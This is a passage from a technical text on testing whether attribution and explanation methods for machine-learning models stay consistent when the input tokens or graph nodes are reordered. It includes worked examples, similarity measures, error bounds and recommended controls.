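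rᵢ(ρx) = ρ r_π(i)(x).

This step relies on the baseline being invariant, since the value put into position i must equal the value that would have gone into π(i). Because f is invariant, ρ can then be dropped, and position i in the shuffled input gets the score that π(i) had in the original input, as equivariance requires.

The step also assumes that each unit the method blanks is still a unit it would blank after the shuffle. This holds when the method blanks single tokens, but not when it blanks a sliding window of two adjacent tokens. For example, "dull" and "but" are adjacent in "dull but charming" and may not be after a shuffle.

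### What the baseline has to look like

A baseline is invariant to token reordering exactly when its rows are identical. Each row can be zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues suggest for text, or contain the padding token or the average word vector. For invariance to node relabelling, every node needs the same baseline features.

A real text rarely qualifies as a baseline that preserves equivariance. For example, the baseline for the additive review model could be "superb but tedious", with weights of +4 for "superb" and −3 for "tedious". Ablation and Integrated Gradients then both score each word by its weight minus the weight of the baseline word in the same position. "Dull but charming" gets (−2 − 4, 0 − 0, 3 + 3) = (−6, 0, +6), so equivariance requires (+6, 0, −6) for "charming but dull". That review actually gets (3 − 4, 0 − 0, −2 + 3) = (−1, 0, +1). The cosine similarity between the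 required and actual scores is −1, the lowest possible value. "Charming" has a positive score in the first review and a negative one in the second, although its weight in the model is the same.

If the tester also reverses the baseline, to "tedious but superb", the second review gets (+6, 0, −6) and the mismatch disappears. Kim and colleagues state their theorem in this form, where transforming the input and the baseline together transforms the attribution. The theorem holds for any baseline. The stricter version, which keeps the baseline fixed, requires a baseline with identical rows.

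### From embedding dimensions to tokens

Language models represent each token as an embedding, a row of d learned numbers, so a gradient method returns d scores per token, but users usually want one. Reordering the tokens moves whole rows, so equivariance is preserved if the same function reduces each row separately to one score, such as the sum of its entries or its norm (length). Dividing these scores by their total or their maximum also preserves equivariance, because reordering changes neither.

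Summing each word's row of scores and taking the row's norm are both equivariant, but they can give different explanations. Suppose the rows are (−3, 1) for "dull" and (1, 2) for "charming". The sums are −2 and +3, which makes "charming" the more important word. The norms are 3.2 and 2.2, which reverses the ranking and discards the signs.

### Shapley values and random baselines

The exact Shapley value of feature i averages its effect over all sets S of other features:

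φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. If the model and the baseline are both invariant, the value of a set after a permutation equals the value of the corresponding set before it. The weight in square brackets depends only on the size of the set. The permutation therefore only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so each score moves with its feature.

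Some versions average over a distribution of baselines. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that these satisfy the symmetry property only if the distribution is symmetric in the same features as the function. They give an example for a related version, which fills in missing features from the distribution. The function is f = x + y, where x and y are independent and each equal 1 or 2. Input x equals 2 with probability p, and y equals 2 with probability q. At (2, 2), their scores are 1 − p and 1 − q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the scores are 0.1 and 0.5, although the function treats the two inputs alike and their values are equal.

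Expected Gradients needs the same condition. Crabbé and van der Schaar remark that the equivariance of Integrated Gradients carries over to it, which is true if every reordering of a baseline is as likely as the original. If "superb but tedious" and its five reorderings are equally likely, the average baseline weight in each position is ⅓, and the additive model's scores for "dull but charming" are (−2⅓, −⅓, +2⅔). Each score moves with its word when the review is reordered. Baselines drawn from real reviews break the condition, because words such as "the" are more common at the start of a review than elsewhere. Shuffling each baseline at random before using it restores the condition.

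### Equivariance on average and in each run

The tokens in a 128-token review can be ordered in about 4 × 10²¹⁵ ways, so software estimates Shapley values from a random sample of these orders. The general argument still applies if we treat the random draws s as a third input, which the relabelling also rearranges: e(f, ρx, ρs) = ρe(f, x, s). If the sampling treats all positions alike, ρs is as likely as s. The explanations of ρx then have the same distribution as the rearranged explanations of x, and therefore the same average, although two individual runs can still disagree.

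We can again use f = min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3), a zero baseline and a single sampled order. If x₁ comes first, switching it on leaves the minimum at 0, and x₂ then raises it to 1, so the scores are (0, 1). The other order gives (1, 0). Averaging the two gives the exact answer, (½, ½). If we swap the inputs to (3, 1) and use a fresh random seed, the result matches the swapped original scores only half the time.

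Fixing the seed makes this worse, because it replaces random variation with a fixed dependence on the index. If the seed always puts x₁ first, both inputs receive (0, 1), but equivariance requires the second to receive (1, 0), so the swap test fails every time. A tester who wants agreement in each run has to swap the sampled order along with the features, so that the feature that came first before the swap still comes first after it.

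More samples reduce the disagreement slowly. In this example, the standard deviation of each score is 0.5 for one order, 0.05 for 100 orders and 0.005 for 10,000. GradientSHAP, which samples random baselines instead of orders, behaves similarly, and its equivariance scores are below 1 in Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments.

LIME is equivariant in principle if it uses every combination of kept and removed tokens, weights each combination according to how many tokens it keeps, and fits a linear model that has a unique solution and penalises all coefficients equally. If it samples combinations at random, it is equivariant only on average. Some versions for text return one score per distinct word, so reordering the review should not change any word's score. But if the software numbers words in order of first appearance, the same seed removes different words from the original and reordered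 reviews.

If GNNExplainer draws the starting weights of all edges independently from one distribution, the distribution of its results is also equivariant under node relabelling. However, one run on the original graph and one on the relabelled graph can still select different edges.

### Influential training examples

Influence functions depend on the test input only through its loss. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that if the model is invariant, transforming the input changes neither the loss nor the scores of the training examples. The proof doesn't require the transformation to be a permutation or orthogonal, and it doesn't need a baseline.

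The proof for influence functions requires f_θ(ρx) = f_θ(x) for all θ near the trained values, not just at them. An influence function differentiates the loss with respect to the parameters θ, and two losses can be equal at the trained values while their derivatives differ. A small regression shows how a model can be invariant at the trained values but not at nearby ones. Suppose we fit f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ by least squares to the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), each included once with target 0 and once with target 2. The fit gives θ₁ = θ₂ = 1, so the trained model is x₁ + x₂, which is exactly invariant to swapping its inputs.

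The loss is half the squared error, summed over the training set, and its matrix of second derivatives is twice the identity. The training example with input (1, 0) and target 0 has the loss gradient (1, 0). For the test input (1, 3) with target 0, the gradient is 4 · (1, 3) = (4, 12), and the influence, up to sign, is ½ · 4 = 2. Swapping the test input's coordinates gives (3, 1), for which the gradient is (12, 4) and the influence is 6. The swap doesn't change the trained model's output, but it triples the influence of the training example. If the model had a single shared weight, θ(x₁ + x₂), the two test losses would be equal at every θ, so the influence would not change.

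Bag-of-words networks and message-passing networks with order-free pooling satisfy the stronger condition, since their symmetry holds for every setting of the weights. A model that learned its symmetry only from transformed data may not satisfy it. TracIn, another loss-based method, multiplies gradients at several training checkpoints, so it requires the condition around each checkpoint. Crabbé and van der Schaar differentiate only with respect to the last layer to save computation. It is then enough that the last layer receives the same values for both versions of the input.

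Representation similarity scores a training example by the dot product of its internal state with the test input's, so the scores are invariant if the states come from an invariant layer. Suppose the additive review model has a layer that lists the word weights in order. For the training review "charming but slow", with weights (3, 0, −1), the dot product at that layer is −6 + 0 − 3 = −9 with "dull but charming" and 9 + 0 + 2 = 11 with "charming but dull". After the model adds up the weights, the state is 2 for the training review and 1 for the test review in either order, so the product is 2 both times.

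### Concept classifiers

The same condition is sufficient for concept classifiers, which also read a layer of the model. A classifier that reads the ordered list of weights could learn to report "praise" whenever the first entry is positive. It would then find praise in "charming but dull" but not in "dull but charming". A classifier that reads the summed state cannot distinguish the two phrases. A classifier on the ordered list can still be invariant if it treats every position alike, but the usual training procedure doesn't ensure this.

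### The constant-shift test

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed a test that changes the model together with the input. They add a constant vector m to every input and adjust the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it. If a unit in that layer computes wᵀx + b, its new bias is b − wᵀm. The adjusted network has the same weights as the original, and its output and gradients at x + m match the original's at x. They argue that the explanation should be the same too, a property they call input invariance.

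In the notation of the general argument, the test compares e(f, x) with e(g·f, x + m), where g is the shift. The test does not require f to be invariant to the shift, and f generally isn't.

An example with one input shows the effect. Let f₁(x) = 2x and x = 3, so the output is 6. Shifting the input by 1 gives x′ = 4, and f₂(x′) = 2x′ − 2 still outputs 6.

| Method | First model, x = 3 | Second model, x′ = 4 |
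|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 · 3 = 6 | 2 · 4 = 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 in both | 2 · (3 − 0) = 6 | 2 · (4 − 0) = 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline moves from 0 to 1 | 2 · (3 − 0) = 6 | 2 · (4 − 1) = 6 |

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on two versions of a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. One version takes pixels from 0 to 1, and the other takes pixels from −1 to 0. Gradients gave identical heatmaps for both versions, but gradient times input did not. Integrated Gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a baseline set to the lowest pixel value in the data, a value that moves with a uniform shift. Both baselines failed under a checkered-box shift. Using a shift built from a drawing of a cat, Kindermans and colleagues made the cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

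### Should the baseline move with the data?

Kindermans and colleagues treat the baseline as a setting of the method that the user must choose without a general rule. Sundararajan and Najmi treat it as a separate input, and their condition of affine scale invariance requires that a change of units not alter the attribution when it converts the function, the input and the baseline together. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 units of electricity demand per degree Celsius, with an input of 20 °C and a baseline of 10 °C. The attribution is 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5. In Fahrenheit, the weight is 0.5/1.8, the input is 68 and the baseline is 50, so the attribution is still 5. If the baseline stays at 10, it now means 10 °F, or about −12 °C, and the attribution rises to 16.1.

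Integrated Gradients satisfies the condition. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives a short proof for a family of methods that includes the economics counterpart of Integrated Gradients. A shift cancels in the difference between input and baseline. Rescaling a feature by c multiplies that difference by c and divides the derivative by c, so their product is unchanged.

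On this view, part of the digit result comes from a conversion mistake. An all-zero image is black when pixels are encoded from 0 to 1 and white when they are encoded from −1 to 0, so the two runs compared the digit with opposite references. The score of 8 in the small example is also correct as the change in output from input 0 to input 4, since f₂(4) − f₂(0) = 6 − (−2) = 8.

But a baseline that moves by exactly m passes for every shift, including the cat, because (x + m) − (x̄ + m) = x − x̄. The tester must know m to supply that baseline, and a user who receives a finished network often doesn't know how its developers encoded the data. Kindermans and colleagues worry most about audio and language, where nobody would spot a shift like the cat by eye. In a text model, adding the same vector to every word embedding and correcting the next layer's bias leaves the classifier unchanged, but an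 all-zero baseline then stands for a different reference. The baseline's rows are still identical, so the method passes the reordering test in both encodings while giving different scores in each.

When the encoding or units change, the baseline should change with them so that it keeps its meaning. Similarly, if a baseline assigns values to particular atoms, those values should stay with their atoms when the nodes are relabelled. A reordered review, however, is a new input to the same model. If the software stores one baseline for all reviews, the tester should not reorder it with the review, because that would hide a dependence on position that users will encounter.

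### Methods, assumptions and guarantees

All rows of the table assume an exactly invariant model. "Permutation action" means that the transformation only reorders features.

| Method | Further assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Differentiable at the input; orthogonal action | Equivariance in each run |
| Gradient times input | Differentiable at the input; permutation action | Equivariance in each run |
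| Integrated Gradients, with any fixed set of steps | Differentiable along the path; permutation action; invariant baseline | Equivariance in each run |
| Blur and Guided Integrated Gradients | None that covers all permutations in general | No general guarantee |
| Feature ablation, exact Shapley values | Permutation action; invariant baseline | Equivariance in each run |
| DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation | Permutation action; invariant baseline; relabelling gives back the same network, step by step | Equivariance in each run |
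| Expected Gradients, computed exactly | Permutation action; invariant distribution of baselines | Equivariance in each run |
| GradientSHAP | As for Expected Gradients; random draws | Equivariance on average |
| Sampled Shapley values, LIME | Permutation action; invariant baseline; sampling and fitting treat positions alike | Equivariance on average |
| Influence functions, TracIn | Invariance at all nearby parameter values | Invariance in each run |
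| Representation similarity, concept classifiers | The layer they read is invariant | Invariance in each run |

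## Measuring how far an explanation departs from the expected behaviour

A proof of invariance or equivariance applies to a method's formula, but the software that implements the formula may contain a mistake. Some methods also have no proof, or are equivariant only on average. For these cases, Crabbé and van der Schaar define two scores that measure how closely the explanations of a given input follow the expected behaviour.

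### The two scores

The invariance score and the equivariance score of a method e on an input x are

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g s[e(ρ[g]x), e(x)]

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g s[e(ρ[g]x), ρ′[g]e(x)],

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group, the sum runs over all of them, and s is the similarity between two explanations. For explanations made of real numbers, s is the cosine similarity, a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖), which divides the dot product by the two lengths and ranges from −1 to 1. For categorical explanations, s is the share of matching entries. If a detector for four concepts reports "present, absent, absent, present" for a molecule and "present, absent, present, present" after relabelling, three of the four entries match and the similarity is 0.75.

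The average includes the identity, on which a deterministic method always scores 1. In a group with two members, a method that scores 0 on the other member therefore still averages 0.5, so a tester with a small group should leave the identity out. In large groups, including the identity has a negligible effect on the average.

### Running the test

A 128-token review has too many possible token orders to enumerate, so the tester samples transformations uniformly at random and averages over the sample.

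1. Check the model's own invariance and record the largest change in its output.
2. Compute the reference explanation e(x) for an input x.
3. Draw a transformation g and build the transformed input ρ[g]x, including masks, edge lists and anything else the model receives.
4. Compute the new explanation e(ρ[g]x), with a new random seed if the method uses one.
5. Build the expected explanation, which is ρ′[g]e(x) for an attribution and e(x) for training examples or concepts.
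6. Store the similarity between the new explanation and the expected one.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the chosen number of transformations and average the results to get the score for x.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for every test input, then run the controls described below.

Testing 1,000 inputs with 50 transformations each requires 51,000 explanations, one for each original input and one for each transformed version. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, give LIME's default as 5,000 samples per explanation, so a LIME test of this size would take 255 million calls to the model.

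### How large the sampling error is

Crabbé and van der Schaar use 50 transformations per input for molecules and for three-dimensional point clouds. They bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to fall from its expected value. With N inputs, M transformations per input and similarities between −1 and 1,

P(|estimated score − exact score| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−N·M·t²/2).

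For N = 1,000, M = 50 and t = 0.02, the exponent is −10, and the probability of an error of 0.02 or more is at most 2 exp(−10), or about 0.00009. Their molecule test has only 433 inputs, which gives an exponent of −4.33 and a much weaker bound of 0.026. They also plotted the estimates against the number of transformations, and the curves had levelled off by 50.

The bound requires independent draws, but the estimator as Crabbé and van der Schaar write it applies one list of 50 transformations to every input. An unlucky list can then shift the results for all inputs in the same direction, so only the 50 draws count towards the bound. The bound becomes 2 exp(−0.01) ≈ 1.98, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Drawing new transformations for each input solves the problem. If the explanation method is random, the reference explanation also needs a new run for each comparison,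 since one unusual reference would lower all 50 similarities.

Even with independent draws, the figure of 0.00009 describes only how well 50 transformations approximate the average over the whole group for those 1,000 test inputs. If the inputs are a random sample from a larger population, they are the independent units, and the same inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.086 of the population average. Improving this guarantee requires more inputs, not more transformations per input. A different kind of data needs a separate test. Crabbé and van der Schaar ran one such test, in which they trained image classifiers on one collection of photographs and scored their explanations on another. The average equivariance was 0.87 for Integrated Gradients, 0.85 for DeepLIFT and 0.81 for GradientSHAP, consistent with the results on the original collection.

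The score of a single input is also less certain than the average. With 50 transformations, the 95% bound for one input is ±0.38. This bound is conservative because it allows for similarities anywhere from −1 to 1. If the 50 similarities have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is 0.014. A tester who wants to identify the inputs with the worst explanations should report the spread of the similarities for each input and retest the suspicious inputs with more transformations.

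### How cosine similarity misleads

Cosine similarity ignores scale. If the expected explanation is (20, 3, 2, 1) and the software returns (40, 6, 4, 2), the similarity is 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar defend this because the ranking of the features and the ratios between their scores are unchanged. That is reasonable for a user who only wants to know which words matter most. But Integrated Gradients scores are supposed to add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. If that difference is 26, as the expected scores imply, the returned scores are wrong because they add up to 52. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) avoids this problem when measuring models. It estimates the average length of the difference between the two results from 100 sampled transformations. Testers can do the same for explanations and divide by the length of the expected explanation.

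Another difficulty is that unrelated explanations often have a cosine similarity well above 0, because many methods return only positive scores, for example by taking absolute values or the length of each token's row. Suppose two vectors have d entries each, all drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The product of an entry from each vector averages ¼, and the square of an entry averages ⅓. For large d, the dot product is therefore close to d/4 and each squared length is close to d/3, so the cosine similarity is close to (d/4)/(d/3) = 0.75. For a method that returns only positive scores, a similarity of 0.75 may mean that the two explanations have nothing in common. For independent entries that are positive and negative equally often, the similarity would be close to 0.

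A tester can find the chance level by randomly shuffling the scores in one of the two explanations before comparing them. If the chance level is 0.75, a cosine similarity of 0.90 is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement (0.15 out of 0.25). Subtracting each explanation's mean score before taking the cosine moves the chance level to 0 and gives the Pearson correlation.

This correction creates a problem with padding. Plain cosine similarity doesn't change when both vectors gain zeros, but other measures count those zeros as agreement. Suppose a review has 40 real tokens in 128 places, and the 88 padded places always get 0. If the scores of the real tokens are again independent and uniform, the Pearson correlation rises from about 0 to 0.67, because real tokens get higher scores than padding in both explanations. The share of matching entries is also inflated, since a keep-or-drop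 mask that is wrong for all 40 real tokens still matches in 88 of 128 places, or 69%. The tester should remove padding before computing any similarity.

One large entry can also dominate the cosine similarity. The explanations (20, 3, 2, 1) and (20, 1, 2, 3) have a similarity of 0.99, although their last three entries are in reverse order. The cosine is undefined if either explanation is all zeros, and some software then returns 0. Two all-zero explanations agree perfectly, so the tester needs to handle them separately.

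### Other similarity measures

Rank correlation compares the order of the features and ignores the sizes of their scores. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two explanations have in common. The largest absolute difference is the largest error on any single feature, in the units of the scores. In the table, the rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, and both rank-based measures order the features by the absolute value of their scores.

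| Expected explanation | Explanation obtained | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap | Largest absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 3, 2, 1) | (40, 6, 4, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| (20, 3, 2, 1) | (20, 1, 2, 3) | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (20, 3, 2, 1) | (−20, 3, 2, 1) | −0.93 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| (1.03, 1.02, 1.01, 1.00) | (1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03) | 0.9998 | −1 | 0 | 0.03 |

In the third row, the most important feature changes sign, but the rank-based measures do not detect it. In the last row, they are too sensitive, because differences of 0.03 reverse the whole order. Top-k overlap also has a chance level, equal to k divided by the number of features, which is 4% for the top 5 of 128 tokens but 50% for the top 10 of 20. When scores are tied, a fixed tie-breaking rule can also raise the overlap without improving the explanation.

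*The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) shows that the choice of similarity measure can decide the outcome of a test on LIME. Burger and colleagues replaced words with near-synonyms and looked for cases where the predicted class stayed the same but the explanation changed. For one description of heartburn, replacing two words gave a similarity of 0.10, 0.50, 0.72 or 0.90 between the two explanations, depending on the measure. On a set of symptom descriptions, attacks that tried to push the similarity below 0.50 succeeded every time with the measure they call Kendall's tau, and 2% of the time with a weighted overlap.

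Part of this gap comes from the formula. Kendall's tau normally counts the pairs of features that two lists put in opposite order, but the formula that Burger and colleagues print counts the positions at which the lists differ. If the last of ten words moves to the top, all ten positions change and the printed formula gives a similarity of 0. Only 9 of the 45 pairs change order, so the usual coefficient would be 0.6. A tester should therefore publish the formula along with the name of the measure.

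They preferred rank-biased overlap, which compares the top 1, the top 2 and so on down the two lists, and gives the first comparisons the most weight. A parameter p between 0 and 1 sets how quickly the weights shrink. This measure also comes in different versions. The formula in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 − pᵏ for two identical lists of length k, so with p = 0.9 and k = 6, an explanation compared with itself scores only 0.47. The 2024 version has an extra term that restores the maximum to 1. Comparing an explanation with itself before the test would reveal the difference.

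No single measure is enough. For attributions, cosine similarity (reported with its chance level), top-k overlap (with k set to the number of features users will see), and the largest absolute difference together detect most of what each would miss alone.

### Controls

A randomised method can give different explanations for the same text and model. Burger, Chen and Le measured this for LIME on three sets of texts. They kept the texts and classifiers the same, varied the number of samples between 1,000 and 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one from 5,000 samples. The average similarity was 84% for symptom descriptions, 82% for tweets and 71.5% for film reviews. They argue that earlier research that used only 500 samples greatly overestimated how unstable LIME is.

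The rerun control isolates this noise. The tester explains the same untransformed input twice with different seeds, using the same number of samples as in the main test, and computes the similarity between the two explanations. If relabelling the input rearranges the whole distribution of explanations, as it does for methods that are equivariant on average, the transformed score and the rerun control should agree, apart from sampling error. This is because permuting both explanations leaves their cosine similarity unchanged, so comparing a transformed run with the expected explanation is statistically the same as comparing two reruns. If the rerun control is 0.86 and the transformed score is 0.85, noise explains nearly all of the shortfall from 1. If the transformed score is 0.60 instead, the method also depends on position. The tester has to report both numbers, because a method that returns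 pure noise also has no gap between them.

Fixing the seed removes the noise from the reruns but not from the test. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with one sampled order per run, the rerun control and the transformed score both average 0.5 with new seeds. With a fixed seed, the control is 1 and the transformed score is 0, because the seed ties the noise to positions. A fixed-seed run is worth reporting separately if users will run the software that way, but the gap between the two scores comes partly from the seed.

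Another control, which checks the test itself, is an explainer that deliberately depends on position, for example by giving the token in position t the score t whatever the token is. This explainer must fail the test. With 128 tokens, its average cosine similarity over all reorderings is 0.753, so a threshold of 0.7 would pass an explainer that ignores the words. Subtracting the mean from the scores first brings the average similarity to 0, as it should be. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) used random attributions for a similar purpose. Its rank-based measure of faithfulness gave 0.12 for random scores and 0.99 for gradient saliency on a function with a known formula.

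The other control is a method proven to behave as expected, such as feature ablation with an all-zero baseline on a bag-of-words model. It must pass to numerical precision. Cosine similarity is not sensitive enough to check this, because an error of 0.1% at right angles to the explanation lowers it by only 0.0000005. The largest absolute difference is better, with the same relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵ as in the model check. If the proven method fails, the likely causes are a wrong permutation, a mask that was not permuted with the input, or dropout left on. The tester should fix these before judging any other method.

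Measures for networks can be badly misleading without such a check. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) examined a score called LEE, which ranked a provably equivariant model last and an untrained network first. Nearly constant features score well on LEE because a transformation hardly changes them. Cosine similarity has the same flaw, as the last row of the table of measures shows. *SEIS* (2026), which scores the internal states of networks, used both kinds of control. Its scores were high when nothing changed and negligible for a random baseline.

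### Reporting the result

An average can hide very different failures. If 990 inputs score 1 and 10 score 0, the average is 0.99, the same as when every input scores 0.99. Crabbé and van der Schaar use box plots over the test inputs, which show the difference. A report of the worst score should also give the number of transformations tried, because the lowest score tends to fall as that number grows. If an input passes all 50 transformations tried, its failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

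A report on a random attribution method might contain the following invented numbers.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Sample | 1,000 reviews, 50 new reorderings for each |
| Largest change in the model's logits | 0.000003 |
| Average equivariance score (cosine) | 0.71 |
| Median and 5th percentile over reviews | 0.74 and 0.48 |
| Lowest single similarity | 0.12 |
| Rerun control | 0.86 |
| Gap between score and rerun control | −0.15, 95% interval −0.16 to −0.14 |
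| Chance level, from shuffled explanations | 0.02 |
| Average top-5 overlap | 0.58 |
| Proven method, largest relative difference | 0.0000004 |

The model's output barely changes and the proven method passes, so neither the model nor the test code explains the low score. Noise accounts for a drop from 1 to 0.86. The remaining drop of 0.15 is evidence that the method depends on position, and the next step would be to inspect the method's baseline and how it handles seeds. The interval should be calculated from the per-review gaps, because the 50 comparisons for one review are not independent evidence about other reviews.

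The threshold for a low score also depends on the use. Crabbé and van der Schaar show DeepLIFT heatmaps that look qualitatively different after an image is rotated or reflected, with cosine similarities between 0.66 and 0.72. In their GradientSHAP examples on pictures of clothes, the similarity is as low as 0.06.

### Comparison with small-perturbation tests

Jiao and colleagues trace one small-perturbation test to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who proposed a criterion based on how fast explanations change between nearby inputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared their equivariance score with max-sensitivity, for which they let each input entry change by up to 0.02. They used 1,000 heartbeat recordings and a network that had become approximately invariant to time shifts by training on shifted data.

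Higher sensitivity was loosely associated with lower equivariance across recordings. The correlation was −0.62 for Integrated Gradients, −0.48 for GradientSHAP, −0.38 for feature permutation, −0.31 for occlusion (which blanks a sliding window) and −0.23 for ablation. Based on the squared correlations, one measure accounts for between 5% and 38% of the variation in the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that their scores should complement sensitivity rather than replace it.

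The comparison covers one dataset and one network that is only roughly invariant. On an exactly invariant network, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would score 1 on every recording, so there would be no variation to correlate. Differences in scale may also partly explain the weak relationship, since doubling an explanation doubles its sensitivity but leaves its cosine similarity unchanged.

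An explainer can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. The explainer that gives position t the score t has a sensitivity of 0, the best possible value, because its output never changes, but it fails the reordering test. An explainer that returns 1,000 times the input is equivariant under reordering, but with 128 entries its sensitivity is about 226. Small perturbations are also hard to interpret for text and molecules, because changing the entry for a token or an atom from 1 to 0.98 produces an input that corresponds to no text or molecule.

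## Testing a bag-of-words model by reordering tokens

An additive model is too easy a test case, because each word has the same effect whatever surrounds it. A small model in which two words interact is more useful:

f(x) = c_good − 2·c_good·c_not.

Here c_good and c_not are the counts of "good" and "not" in the text. The word "film" has no effect, so the output is +1 for "good film" and 1 − 2 = −1 for "not good film". Since the output depends only on these counts, it is −1 for all six orders of "not good film".

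### Three words in a new order

Leave-one-out deletion removes one token at a time and records how far the output falls. For this model, it gives the same scores as ablation with an all-zero baseline, because neither a deleted token nor a row of zeros adds anything to the counts.

- Without "not", the text is "good film" and the output is +1, so the score of "not" is −1 − 1 = −2.
- Without "good", the text is "not film" and the output is 0, so the score of "good" is −1 − 0 = −1.
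- Without "film", the text is "not good" and the output is still −1, so the score of "film" is 0.

The attribution is (−2, −1, 0). "Good" has a negative score because its presence lowers the output from 0 to −1 when "not" is also in the text.

The tester then reorders the text to "good film not". Its tokens were originally second, third and first, so the tester stores the index list (2, 3, 1). Reading the old scores in that order gives the expected explanation, (−1, 0, −2). Running deletion on the new text gives the same scores, so the cosine similarity is 1. The other orders also give a similarity of 1, so the equivariance score is 1.

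If the tester forgets to reorder the first explanation, they compare (−2, −1, 0) with (−1, 0, −2). The dot product is 2 and each vector has a squared length of 5, so the similarity is 2/5 = 0.4. Over all six orders, this mistake gives a correct method an average similarity of 0.6.

Applying the index list backwards is a similar mistake but harder to notice. The inverse of (2, 3, 1) is (3, 1, 2), which turns the old scores into (0, −2, −1), and the similarity is again 0.4. But a swap of two tokens is its own inverse, so testing the code only on swaps gives a perfect score. Four of the six orders of three words are their own inverses (the original order and the three swaps), which raises the average similarity under this mistake to 0.8. A trial run should therefore include at least one reordering that moves three tokens in a cycle.

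### A baseline that depends on position

Suppose the software replaces each token with the one at the same position in a stored text, "good film film", instead of deleting it. The model's output for "not good film" is −1. Replacing the first token gives "good good film", whose output is 2, so "not" scores −1 − 2 = −3. Replacing the second gives "not film film", whose output is 0, so "good" scores −1. Replacing the third changes nothing, because both texts have "film" there, so it scores 0. The attribution is (−3, −1, 0).

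The expected explanation for "good film not" is therefore (−1, 0, −3). But the first replacement now swaps "good" for itself, so that word scores 0. "Film" also scores 0. Replacing "not" with "film" gives an output of 1, so "not" scores −2. The actual explanation is (0, 0, −2).

The score for "good" is now zero and the score for "not" has shrunk by a third, yet the cosine similarity is 6/(√10 · 2) = 0.95. The results for all six orders depend only on which word comes first, because the software replaces that word with "good".

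| First word of the text | Score of "not" | Score of "good" | Score of "film" | Cosine with the original explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" (two orders, including the original) | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| "good" (two orders) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| "film" (two orders) | −2 | −1 | +1 | 0.90 |

The equivariance score is the average over the six orders, which is also 0.95. In the last row, "film" has a positive score although the model ignores the word, because the score measures what would happen if another "good" replaced it.

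The cosine stays high because it squares the scores. In the expected explanation (−1, 0, −3), "good" contributes only 1 of the squared length of 10. If the scores set to zero make up a fraction q of the squared length, the cosine falls to √(1 − q), here √0.9 = 0.95. The change from −3 to −2 doesn't affect the cosine, because "not" is then the only word with a nonzero score and cosine ignores scale. If all 128 tokens of a longer review should have equal scores and the software returns 0 for 12 of them, the same formula gives √(116/128) = 0.95.

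Correcting for chance does not help much in this example. Subtracting each explanation's mean before comparing (0, 0, −2) with (−1, 0, −3) still gives a cosine of 0.94. Top-1 overlap is perfect because "not" is the highest-scoring word in every row of the table. The largest absolute difference is 1, which is a third of the largest expected score and far outside any rounding tolerance. For a deterministic method on an exactly invariant model, this difference establishes a failure, and a cosine of 0.95 should not count as nearly passing.

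A baseline with the same token in every position removes the dependence on order. "Film film film" gives (−2, −1, 0), the same as deletion, because "film" has no effect on the model. "Good good good" gives −3 for "not", 0 for "good" and +1 for "film", whatever the order of the text. Both baselines have an equivariance score of 1, so the test can rule out "good film film" but can't help a user choose between these two. That choice depends on whether the user wants to know what each word adds compared with a neutral word or compared with another "good".

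### Repeated words and ties

A deterministic, equivariant method gives identical tokens equal scores. If a text repeats a word, a tester can therefore look for unequal scores on the copies of that word in a single explanation, which is quicker than shuffling the tokens.

Deletion passes this check. The output for "good film good" is 2, and removing either copy of "good" lowers it to 1, so the scores are (1, 0, 1). Using the stored baseline "good film film" fails the check, with scores of (0, 0, 1), because the baseline has "good" in the first position but "film" in the third. The check also applies to different words that share a token. Many tokenisers replace every word outside their vocabulary with one "unknown" token, so the model cannot distinguish these words and they must all have the same score.

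Max-pooling can break the rule even without a baseline. It keeps the largest value over all positions, which does not depend on their order. Suppose a model gives "good" the value 1 and every other word 0, and outputs the largest value in the text. In "good film good", the two copies of "good" tie for the maximum. Some software sends the whole gradient to the first tied position, so gradient times input returns (1, 0, 0). In half of all reorderings, the copy that came first now comes second, and the score of 1 moves to the other copy. The similarity is 0 in those cases, so the equivariance score is 0.5. With m tied copies, the equivariance score is 1/m, or 0.2 for a word that occurs five times. Software that divides the gradient equally between tied positions returns (½, 0, ½) and passes the test.

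Deletion returns (0, 0, 0) on this model because the remaining copy keeps the maximum at 1. The test code therefore needs its special case for all-zero explanations.

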